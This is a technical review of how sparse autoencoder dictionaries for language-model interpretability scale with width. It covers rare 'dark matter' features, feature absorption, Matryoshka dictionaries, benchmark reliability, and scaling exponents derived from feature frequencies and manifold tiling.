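In the same July 2024 update, Anthropic's Chris Olah argued that most of a model's features may be too rare for dictionaries to find. The widest Sonnet dictionary, which he says has 13 million features, has latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude also knows about small coffee shops there and can answer questions about street intersections. Olah assumes that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. He makes a similar argument about people, since Claude knows who he is but the dictionary is far from having a latent for him. Models might also have features for individual memorised passages, which could be extremely numerous and rare.

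He compares these features to dark matter, in the original sense of matter that astronomers can't observe directly but whose influence they can.

If the Sonnet threshold and the quadratic compute estimate given earlier still hold at that scale, finding features a hundred times rarer would take about 10,000 times as much compute. Olah notes that each of these features matters less because it is rare. Together they could still matter, since a billion features that each occur once in a billion tokens would average one occurrence per token.

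The argument's weakest assumption is that everything a model knows about has its own feature. Claude might instead represent a particular coffee shop as a combination of broader features, like New York City in Templeton and colleagues' example. Breaking the Einstein latent into parts makes this more plausible, but those parts describe a dictionary, so they can't show how the model itself represents Einstein.

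The argument also depends on rare features being present at the layer under study. A model may retrieve facts about a coffee shop only when a question needs them, and perhaps in other layers. The argument also depends on training methods not becoming far more efficient. Olah calls whether they will a critical open question, and thinks an improvement of several orders of magnitude is very uncertain but not totally impossible. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like comments at a lab meeting, and this one contains no measurement of how many features a model has.

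### Tests where the features are known

When researchers build synthetic activations from directions they chose, they can count exactly how many of those directions a dictionary recovers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave each dictionary 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity.

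When all features were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries also found almost none. The researchers think TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about once in 16 samples to once in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so their reconstruction error was about the same even though TopK found roughly five times as many features as the others.

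A threshold of 1/*N*, as in the Sonnet test, predicts that a dictionary with 3,200 latents finds the features that appear in more than one in 3,200 samples, which are 54% of them. If TopK found exactly the most frequent 43%, its threshold was about one in 1,100, fairly close to the prediction. For the other designs it would be about one in 35, so the Sonnet rule, which came from ReLU dictionaries, may not apply to every design. But this synthetic data is unusually crowded, because random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, more than twice as much as in GPT-2 small.

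*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found, in theory and on synthetic data, that dictionaries generally fail to recover all the features unless very few are active at the same time. This condition is different from rarity, because a rare feature can still always appear alongside many others, which makes it harder to isolate.

A dictionary that is too narrow may also distort the features it does find. Suppose one latent has to represent two orthogonal features of equal strength, A and B, and B occurs on a fifth of the tokens where A occurs and on no others. If we ignore the bias terms, the direction that minimises the squared error is tilted 13 degrees from A towards B. With a second latent, the dictionary could represent both features exactly.

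*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) tests this situation at a larger scale, with 16,384 features and only 4,096 latents. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and scores it by F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best dictionaries reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information, but the dictionaries failed to separate it cleanly.

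Plascencia (2026) reports the most negative result, in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. He tested nested features, which tend to occur together. None of 200 training runs recovered the full set of features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The typical latent had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature, below the 0.95 he required. But about ten times too many latents were active, and the runs covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of dictionary width, sparsity penalty and degree of nesting, so a better choice of penalty might change the result.

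None of these experiments widens the dictionary while keeping the same set of common and rare features, which reproducing Anthropic's Sonnet test would require. Korznikov and colleagues kept the width fixed, and *SynthSAEBench* recommends a single width. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) varies the number of true features from 3,072 to 12,288 but makes them all equally common. A synthetic version of the Sonnet test could show whether the threshold follows 1/*N*, and whether it depends on the number of latents or on the longer training that wider dictionaries usually get.

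## Do the features themselves get better as the dictionary grows?

Latents in wider dictionaries are easier to describe, but they also miss more of the inputs that fit their description. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that all four of their measures of latent quality generally improved with width in dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Later tests on Gemma 2 2B used other measures and found a decline. For example, the average latent fails to activate on about 7% of the texts where it should in a dictionary of 65,000 latents, and on about 14% in one of 1 million. The training objective probably causes much of this decline, since a loss that protects general latents cuts one form of the problem by about 90%.

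### Four measures on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues tested whether latents match known properties using 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the sentiment or language of a text. For each task, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and kept the best classifier. Wider dictionaries generally scored better, but they also have more latents to choose from, which helps their scores even if the typical latent is no better. The gain may not be robust, since Leask and colleagues found no simple trend with width on the same layer.

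The second measure is how well simple token patterns explain when a latent activates. An automatic method takes up to 16 texts that activate the latent and finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it at half strength or more. It then checks which positions in that ending could hold any token. Precision is the share of matches to these patterns that activate the latent, and recall is the share of the latent's activations that the patterns match. For a latent that responds to pranks and puns, precision was 0.97 but recall was only 0.56. Wide dictionaries with few active latents were the easiest to explain this way.

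The researchers also tested the explanations by replacing each latent's activation with the value its patterns predict, decoding the result and measuring GPT-2 small's loss. Wide, sparse dictionaries again did best, with the lowest loss.

For the fourth measure, they set one active latent at a time to zero and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed, over 16 positions. If *v* is the list of all *m* changes, the measure is

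$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert_1}{\lVert v\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

which is 1/*m* if only one score changes and 1 if all change equally. The idea is that a natural unit of the model's computation should affect few outputs. Latents scored 10% to 14%, against 60% for single numbers of the residual stream and about 64% for random changes. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, 10% still corresponds to some 80,000 scores, so the effects are sparse only by comparison.

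Increasing the number of active latents, *k*, made the token patterns worse at explaining latents, but it improved the probes and made the ablation effects sparser, until the last two trends reversed at *k* = 512. *Position* (2025), a paper on how consistently dictionaries find the same features, describes a similar trade-off where the true features are known. The dictionary recovers these features poorly if *k* is below the true number of active features. If *k* is above that number, the dictionary can recover them all but may also learn near-duplicates, and the result depends more on the starting weights. Nobody knows the true number for a language model, so nobody can predict the best *k*.

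At *k* = 512, a dictionary with only 2,048 latents looked misleadingly easy to explain because many of its latents were active on a large share of tokens. If a latent is active on 95% of tokens, the pattern "any token" has 100% recall and 95% precision, although it explains nothing. The test only checks whether a latent is active, but a latent that is nearly always active carries its information in how strongly it activates. Running the model on activation values predicted from the explanations avoids most of this problem, because the result depends on those values.

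### How a general latent gets holes

Suppose the model represents the token "snake" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for words that start with S and one for snakes. A small dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for snakes. On "snake", the "starts with S" latent is active, but the reconstruction misses the snake vector, so the squared error is 1.

A wider dictionary can afford a latent for snakes, and it can use it in two ways. The new latent can point along the snake direction only and activate together with the general one. Or it can point halfway between the two directions and reconstruct "snake" alone, while the general latent stays off:

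| On the token "snake" | Both latents active | Only the snake latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| "Starts with S" latent | on | off |

The second option is sparser, so an L1 penalty favours it. In a TopK dictionary, it frees a place among the *k* active latents. If another latent uses that place to capture a property with strength 0.5, the squared error on the token falls by 0.25. The encoder can easily learn this solution because it only has to give the general latent a weight of −1 on the snake direction, which makes the latent's output on "snake" 1 − 1 = 0.

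In feature absorption, a general latent for "starts with S" fails to activate on some S words, such as "snake". It misses more words as the dictionary grows. The reconstruction still contains the information that "snake" starts with S, so the failure doesn't show up in the reconstruction error or in the downstream loss when the reconstruction is spliced into the model. Someone using the latent as a detector would also struggle to notice, because the words that activate it all start with S.

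Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give an example from a four-layer model trained on children's stories in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer activated on "Lily" or "Sue", which each had their own latent.

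### What gets worse with width

The broadest comparison is in *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025). They trained over 200 dictionaries of seven designs, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They also scored Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to 1 million latents.

For each letter a word can start with, their absorption test trains a classifier on the model's own activations, finds the latents that best match that letter, and measures how much of the letter's direction in the reconstruction comes from other latents. In the example above, this share is 1 for "snake" and 0 for S words without a latent of their own. Averaged over the vocabulary, absorption got worse with width in all the designs, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries, which were built to resist it. Absorption may be worse in running text,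 because the average counts rare and common words equally and common words are the most likely to have their own latents.

First letters are a narrow test, and Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed one that works for any latent in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, had the model write 10 similar ones, and measured the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that also activated it. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with 1 million.

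The new texts seem to be a fair test. When a new text failed to activate a latent, human raters couldn't tell it apart from the latent's real examples 79% of the time, compared with 83% for other real examples. The decline also persists when the dictionaries are weighted to have the same mix of rare and common latents. But the test covers only latents that activate at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 51% of the latents at the narrowest width and 79% at the widest. The true decline is larger if the removed latents are poor detectors, but could be smaller if they just need more context.

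The measures so far point in different directions:

| Measure | Source | Wider dictionary | More active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single latent on 61 tasks | Gao and colleagues | better | better, then worse |
| Token-pattern explanations | Gao and colleagues | better | worse |
| Sparsity of ablation effects | Gao and colleagues | better | better, then worse |
| Descriptions by a language model | Karvonen and colleagues | better | often worse |
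| First-letter absorption | Karvonen and colleagues | worse | better |
| Removing an unwanted concept | Karvonen and colleagues | worse in most designs | sometimes best at moderate values |
| Sensitivity | Tian and colleagues | worse | better |

### How much of this comes from the metrics?

The decline in concept removal is the least trustworthy. The test starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. It then zeroes the latents most related to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart. The main results come from zeroing 20 latents at every width. If a wider dictionary spreads gender over four times as many latents, zeroing 20 leaves more of the gender information in place, even if each latent is good.

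Karvonen and colleagues considered this objection and repeated the test, removing between 5 and 500 latents. Most designs still did worse with 65,000 latents than with 16,000. But each comparison removed the same number of latents from both dictionaries. Removing, say, 20 latents from the narrow dictionary and 80 from the wide one would answer the objection better.

A later audit found deeper problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this metric and a related one, which removes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class suffers. On synthetic data, he built a perfect dictionary from the true features, and 11 of 35 trained dictionaries beat it at concept removal. On Gemma 2 2B, both metrics fell during training when he removed 500 latents, as if training made the dictionaries worse. He recommends using neither. A decline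 with width on these two metrics is therefore weak evidence that the latents themselves got worse. (The audit left out absorption because that test diagnoses one specific failure and isn't a general quality score.)

Some of the improvement with width may also come from the metrics. In the description test, a language model describes a latent and then predicts which of 14 texts activate it. Four do and the other ten are chosen at random, so always answering "no" scores 71%. A latent for snakes could score 100% with the description "animals", since few random texts mention any animal. The more specific a latent is, the less an overly broad description lowers its score. Gao and colleagues warned of this problem in 2024, giving the example of a latent that responds to "don't stop" and "can't stop", where a description that covers every "stop" still scores well on such tests.

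Holes go unnoticed in the same way, because the random texts rarely include any that resemble a latent's examples but fail to activate it. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with 1 million latents, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents with a description score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the texts written to resemble their examples.

Absorption and sensitivity are harder to dismiss, since they directly count inputs on which a latent should activate and doesn't.

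### Does sparsity explain the decline?

Neither result is simply due to wider dictionaries having fewer active latents. Tian and colleagues found the decline at matched sparsity, including in seven designs with about 80 active latents. But a fixed *k* may become more restrictive as the dictionary grows. Suppose a narrow dictionary uses 40 latents on a token, and a wider one has more specific latents for 10 of the same properties. Keeping both the general and specific latents active would take 50 latents. If *k* is 40, either some general latents have to stay off or some other properties will not be represented. This fits the finding that, at a given width, more active latents reduce absorption and raise sensitivity.

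If this were the whole explanation, raising *k* along with the width should prevent the decline. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) did raise both together, in TopK dictionaries trained on GPT-2, and sensitivity still fell. For common features it went from 0.998 to 0.956 after 10 million training tokens. For rare features the figures were:

| Training tokens | 3,072 latents | 12,288 latents | Difference |
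|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.802 | 0.793 | 0.009 |
| 1 million | 0.779 | 0.748 | 0.031 |
| 10 million | 0.650 | 0.585 | 0.065 |

The paper's title names the active budget as the cause, which seems to contradict the Gemma result that more active latents help. Width and *k* change together in this comparison, so it can't separate their effects. One possible explanation is specific to TopK, where a latent can respond to an input and still be set to zero because *k* others respond more strongly. A wider dictionary has more latents that could outrank it, so a latent barely in the top *k* on one text may fall outside it on a similar one.

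The difference grows with training, which is evidence against the idea that wide dictionaries only need more training. But even 10 million tokens is a very short run, and longer ones could behave differently. SAEBench trained every dictionary on 500 million tokens regardless of width, so the widest may have been somewhat undertrained. A lack of variety in the data is less likely to be the problem, because 500 million tokens is several times the sample that Koriagin and colleagues found sufficient for 65,000 latents, and absorption scores also held up in their tests.

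Allowing more active latents might reduce absorption but increase feature splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents on tiny networks whose task limits how many meaningful features they can have. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weaker penalty of 0.01, it kept rising at every width tested, which the paper attributes to the dictionary splitting single features into spurious finer ones.

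### Changing the objective

The best evidence that the objective causes absorption comes from a toy model by Bussmann and colleagues. They built activations from a small tree of features in which a specific feature only occurs together with its more general parent, and gave a standard ReLU dictionary exactly as many latents as features. Its general latents still switched off whenever a specific one was active. Since the features were known and there were enough latents for all of them, neither the metric nor the width can explain the result.

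A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian nesting dolls, changes the loss. It puts its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activation several times, each time using only the first *m* of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and the last term is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the team used *m* = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

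Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and the snake latent is in the last group. The first four reconstructions can't use the snake latent. If the "starts with S" latent stays off on "snake", each of those four misses the S direction and its squared error rises by 1, which adds 4 to the loss. The freed place saves at most 0.25 in each of the five reconstructions, or 1.25 in total, so absorption now increases the loss.

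On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 40 active on average, the two kinds of dictionary compare as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka dictionary's reconstruction error is about 7% higher, at 30% of the variance instead of 28%. Based on the exponents Zaher and colleagues fitted to this model, using roughly 25% to 45% fewer latents in a standard dictionary would raise the error by about as much. Training the Matryoshka dictionary also takes about 50% longer, but nearly all the absorption disappears. Under a scaling law for reconstruction error, it would rank below the standard dictionary at every width.

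Matryoshka's advantage grows with width. From 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka dictionaries improved or stayed level on almost every measure Bussmann and colleagues tried, while other designs often got worse. Some of these measures are the concept-removal tests that failed the later audit, but a separate analysis supports the result. The team trained a second autoencoder on the latents' directions, as Leask and colleagues had done, to measure their overlap. At 36,864 latents, it explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka, indicating less overlap in Matryoshka. The overlap rose with width for BatchTopK but stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka.

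Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries often lose their advantage above 200 active latents. They also found no advantage in concept removal on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts weakly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in the loss makes separate training runs find the same useful latents.

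Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity still falls with width in Matryoshka dictionaries. This is compatible with the absorption results because the two tests cover different latents. First letters are general properties, so their latents probably sit in the early groups, where the loss discourages absorption. The last group takes part only in the full reconstruction, so within it a specific latent can still absorb part of a slightly more general one without increasing the loss. The sensitivity test uses a random sample of latents, and more than half of them come from this last group, which holds 53% of the latents in the 65,536-latent dictionary.

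Using ten nested groups instead of five reduced absorption slightly further, but clearly worsened the spliced-in loss and the description scores. Finer tuning of the number of levels is hard with current benchmarks. When Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with different numbers of levels, three times each, only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

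## Can the exponents be derived from how often features occur?

The exponents can be only partly derived from how often features occur. If every latent captures one feature, and feature frequencies fall as a power of their rank, then the error falls as a power of the width. The exponent of about −0.26 on GPT-2 small would follow if frequencies fell as the rank to the power −1.26, but nobody has measured feature frequencies well enough to check. This derivation could fail if, as a more general model from 2025 allows, some features use up large numbers of latents. A wider dictionary might then keep lowering its error while finding few new features. Most of the evidence suggests that real dictionaries aren't in this situation, though none of it is conclusive.

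### One latent per feature

The argument began as a theory of language models. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model's knowledge consists of discrete pieces called quanta, such as single facts or skills, and that the model learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

To apply the idea to a dictionary, replace the quanta with features. Rank the features from the commonest (*i* = 1) downwards, and suppose that feature *i* occurs on a fraction of tokens proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, with *a* above zero. Suppose also that all features are equally strong and at right angles to each other, so that a missing feature adds the same amount of squared error whenever it occurs. The best dictionary of *n* latents then captures the *n* commonest features, and the remaining error is

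$$L(n) \propto \sum_{i>n} i^{-(1+a)} \approx \int_n^\infty i^{-(1+a)}\,di = \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

The exponent of the scaling law is therefore −*a*. For example, if *a* = 1, the second feature is a quarter as common as the first and the third is a ninth as common. Ten latents then leave 5.8% of the error and a hundred leave 0.6%, close to the tenfold drop the formula predicts.

Strictly, *a* describes each feature's contribution to the squared error, which is the feature's frequency times its average squared strength. If rare features are also weaker, the error falls faster than it would if all features were equally strong.

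Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies were set so that *a* = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rate. The evidence from real language models is weaker. Across six Pythia models, the loss fell as the number of parameters grew, with an exponent of about −0.083, and the researchers tentatively found a matching distribution of quanta. But the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, so most predictions seem to depend on more than one quantum. This complicates the theory for language models, but not for dictionaries, because the squared errors of perpendicular features add together.

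The same reasoning predicts how much data a dictionary needs. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the number of tokens has to grow as $n^{1+a}$ for the *n*th feature to appear often enough. With *a* = 0.26, ten times as many latents would need 18 times as many tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a factor of about 4 on GPT-2 small. But they measured when the average error stopped falling, and the rarest latents barely affect the average, so their result doesn't refute the theory.

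The derivation fails at *a* = 0, where frequency is inversely proportional to rank. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the quantisation model then predicts a scaling exponent of zero, which clearly disagrees with observations of language models. The paper's alternative, the Geometry model, gives more realistic exponents in this case.

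If *a* = 0, a dictionary's error would fall linearly with the logarithm of its width. With a billion features in total, 10,000 latents would leave about 5/9 of the error and 100,000 would leave about 4/9. The slope on log-log axes is about −0.10 between these widths and about −0.12 over the next factor of ten. Over a narrow range, such a curve could easily be mistaken for a power law, so a good power-law fit is weak evidence that the feature frequencies follow one.

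### Features that can absorb many latents

Some features may need more than one latent because they are feature manifolds, which vary along a curve or surface in several dimensions, like the days of the week arranged in a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes for days, ages, temperatures and colours at layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests the model uses the shape.

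A dictionary can reconstruct a circle by combining, in different proportions, a few latents that span its plane. It can also use hundreds of latents that each cover a short arc, which is called tiling. With tiling, one common feature can take up latents that might otherwise have captured rarer features.

The mathematics for this trade-off comes from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which models how a neural network should divide its capacity among clusters of similar data. Larger clusters matter more, but each extra unit of capacity given to the same cluster helps less. In 2025, other researchers adapted this model to sparse autoencoders, replacing clusters with features and capacity with latents.

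Their version makes three assumptions about the dictionary:

- Each latent is active only when one particular feature is present.
- The latent's direction lies within the subspace that this feature occupies.
- The subspaces of different features are at right angles.

The third assumption can't hold exactly under superposition. But together the assumptions let the total loss split into a separate term for each feature. If feature *i* occurs with frequency $p_i$ and gets $m_i$ latents, then

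$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,\ell(m_i), \qquad \sum_i m_i = n$$

where $\ell(m)$ is the loss on one feature, including both the squared error and the sparsity penalty. The researchers assume that this loss is the same function for every feature and falls as $m^{-b}$. A large *b* means that a few latents are enough, and a small *b* means that the loss on a feature keeps falling slowly as the dictionary adds latents to it.

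If training finds the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. One more latent on feature *i* reduces the loss by about $b\,p_i\,m_i^{-(1+b)}$, so this quantity must be equal for all features that have latents. With $p_i \propto i^{-(1+a)}$, this gives

$$m_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+b)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+a}{1+b}$$

Let *F* be the number of features found. The last of them gets about one latent, so $m_i = (F/i)^\gamma$, and adding up all the latents gives

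$$n = F^\gamma \sum_{i=1}^{F} i^{-\gamma}$$

What happens next depends on whether *a* or *b* is larger.

If *a* is smaller than *b*, γ is below one and the sum grows as $F^{1-\gamma}$. The number of features found, *F*, is then proportional to the width *n*. Features with latents and those without both contribute loss proportional to $n^{-a}$. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same result as with one latent per feature.

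If *b* is smaller than *a*, γ is above one and the sum approaches a constant. Then

$$F \propto n^{1/\gamma} = n^{(1+b)/(1+a)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} \propto n^{-b}$$

The number of discovered features now grows more slowly than the dictionary's width. Most of the remaining loss comes from common features that already have many latents, and widening the dictionary keeps adding more latents to them. The researchers call this the pathological regime.

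The loss exponent is therefore −*a* or −*b*, whichever is closer to zero. (When the two are nearly equal, logarithmic corrections blur the boundary.) The table compares the regimes for *a* = 0.5:

| Increase in width | Features found, *b* = 1 | Loss, *b* = 1 | Features found, *b* = 0.05 | Loss, *b* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times as many | 32% of the original | 5 times as many | 89% |
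| 100 times | 100 times | 10% | 25 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 3% | 126 times | 71% |

At *b* = 0.05, the exponent for features found is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7. Each tenfold increase in width therefore doubles the average number of latents per feature.

In the researchers' simulation of this regime, a dictionary with 100 million latents recovered only about 3 million features. The exponents determine how quickly the number of recovered features grows, but not the number itself, which also depends on how much loss a feature's first latent removes compared with later ones. If the first latent removes a lot of loss and later ones remove little, many rare features will get one latent each even though the common ones take most of the dictionary.

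### How fast does the loss on one manifold fall?

To estimate *b*, the researchers trained dictionaries on single artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, adding latents kept reducing the loss, up to at least 10,000 latents for the higher-dimensional spheres. For spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, the slope of the loss curve between 100 and 10,000 latents gave a *b* of about 0.05.

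This value may be too low for predicting reconstruction error. The measured loss includes the sparsity penalty, and some of that penalty remains no matter how finely the latents tile the sphere, which flattens the loss curve. For a pure lookup table without a penalty, the earlier exponent of −2/(*d* − 1) would put *b* between 0.29 and 0.40 in 6 to 8 dimensions.

The result also changed when the points varied in their distance from the centre, which is more realistic because a real feature usually varies in strength. Both ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries then stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, probably because they had learned a basis for the subspace, with one latent for the positive and one for the negative side of each direction. If every feature behaves like this, a feature in *d* dimensions takes at most about 2*d* latents, and the number of features found grows in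 proportion to the width. The researchers think this is probably the strongest argument against pathological scaling.

A likely reason is that a fixed threshold can't separate direction from strength. Suppose a latent is active when the activation's component along its direction exceeds 0.9. For points at distance 1 from the centre, it responds only within 26 degrees of that direction, which makes it a good tile. At distance 2 it responds within 63 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it never responds.

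If this is the reason, the result may not apply to the TopK dictionaries used for the main scaling laws, which have no fixed threshold. Ignoring biases, doubling an activation's strength doubles all the encoder outputs and leaves their order unchanged. TopK might therefore be able to tile a manifold whose strength varies, though other features on the same token could take some of the k places.

Real manifolds may also be less smooth than the artificial ones. The researchers mention "ripples", where a feature with few intrinsic dimensions bends through many other dimensions, and don't know how a dictionary would distribute its latents on such a shape.

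### How quickly do feature frequencies fall?

The researchers tried to estimate *a* by ranking the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they activate. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, activation frequency fell as the rank to the power −0.74 in the dictionary with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in the one with 32,000. They concluded that *a* might be roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

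This conclusion is inconsistent with their own formula. If frequency is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, the slope equals $-(1+a)$, so slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 give $a$ values of −0.26 and −0.43. An $a$ of 0.5 to 0.7 would need slopes of −1.5 to −1.7.

With a negative *a*, the frequencies fall so slowly that the rare features together outweigh the common ones, and the remaining error is no longer a power of the width. At a slope of −0.74, a dictionary with latents for the most common 1% of features would leave 70% of the error, one with latents for 10% would leave 45%, and the curve would keep getting steeper until every feature had a latent. In the fitted laws, the curve flattens instead. The most likely explanation is that feature frequencies fall faster further down the ranking, or that latent frequencies are a poor guide to feature frequencies.

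Taken literally, a negative *a* would also put the dictionaries in the benign regime, because any positive *b* is larger than *a*. The correction therefore weakens the case for pathological scaling, but the one-to-one match between latents and features is too doubtful to support a firm conclusion. Absorption makes general latents activate less often than their features occur, and latents that represent combinations of features activate at different frequencies from the individual features.

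Tiling would distort the ranking most. If one latent is active at a time on each manifold, feature *i*'s occurrences are split among $m_i$ latents, and each activates with frequency $p_i/m_i$. In the pathological example with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.05, the most common latent in a dictionary of 16,000 would be only about 1.5 times as frequent as the rarest. In the Gemma dictionaries, the 100th latent is 14 to 30 times as frequent as the 10,000th, so these dictionaries don't look like the extreme form of tiling in the model.

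A second estimate of *a* assumes that features are the quanta of the subject model. In that case, *a* would equal the exponent with which the model's loss falls as its number of parameters grows. Published values of this exponent for language models are 0.07 (Kaplan and colleagues) and 0.34 (Hoffmann and colleagues). The researchers call this approach highly speculative. If *a* were 0.07, tiling would hardly matter even with *b* = 0.05, because the number of features found would grow as the 0.98 power of the width.

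In the model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as $n^{-(1+a)}$ when discovery keeps pace and as $n^{-(1+b)}$ when it doesn't. In the search for named concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, the threshold frequency for finding a concept fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of live latents, which fits an *a* near zero or a pathological regime with a small *b*. With *a* = 0.26 and no tiling, the threshold should have fallen about 21-fold from the narrowest to the widest dictionary, compared with 11-fold under inverse proportionality. But a factor of two is a small discrepancy for a comparison of three dictionaries, especially since the researchers didn't hold training conditions constant.

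### Do real dictionaries tile manifolds?

If hundreds of latents tiled a low-dimensional manifold, each would point in almost the same direction as its neighbours. The researchers looked for this crowding at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions would be, but few latents had an extremely similar neighbour.

The one exception was that some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In one dictionary of 262,000 latents that the researchers examined, that neighbour was always dead over a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the dictionary had begun to tile a manifold and then lost some tiles during training, when two latents came too close together.

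In a dictionary of 7,680 latents for Inception-v1, an image classifier, a meaningful fraction of latents had very similar neighbours. These may just be duplicates. An L1 penalty does little to prevent duplicates, because two identical latents that each activate at half strength add as much to the penalty as one at full strength.

The test detects tiled curves better than tiled higher-dimensional surfaces. A hundred latents spaced evenly around a circle each have a similarity of 0.998 to their nearest neighbours. But 10,000 latents scattered at random over a sphere in eight dimensions typically have a nearest neighbour about 20 degrees away, a similarity of 0.94. Gemma's dictionaries could therefore tile some higher-dimensional features without producing extremely high similarities.

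Under the allocation rule with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.05, the most common feature would take about a third of all latents at any large width, and the ten most common would take about 70%. Nobody has reported a language-model dictionary in which a few features take such a large share of the latents. A smaller difference between *a* and *b* would spread the latents more evenly, making the concentration harder to notice.

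Bhalla and colleagues find that dictionaries in practice fall between pure spanning and pure tiling. They trained dictionaries of 512 latents on artificial data with 128 dimensions and varied the number of active latents. When about four were active, small groups of latents spanned each manifold well. When more were active, many redundant latents responded at each point and each became less specific, which they call dilution. They report a similar mixture in dictionaries trained on real models.

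Dilution matters because the scaling model assumes that each latent belongs to one feature and that training finds the best allocation. If latents respond to several manifolds at once, the loss doesn't split into separate terms, and counting "features found" becomes ambiguous. A dictionary might represent a manifold well even though none of its latents looks like the whole feature. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes how a group of latents can reconstruct a curved shape that none of them shows alone.

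### Comparing the predictions with the fits

The next table sets the various estimates against the fitted exponents. The predictions concern the reducible error, because the model has no floor.

| Source of the estimate | Assumed value | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Published reading of the Gemma latent frequencies | *a* = 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.5 to −0.7 |
| Scaling of language models with parameters | *a* = 0.07 to 0.34 | −0.07 to −0.34 |
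| Hollow spheres, pathological regime | *b* = 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Lookup table on the same spheres, pathological regime | *b* = 0.29 to 0.40 | −0.29 to −0.40 |
| **Fitted, GPT-2 small at *k* = 32** | | **about −0.26** |
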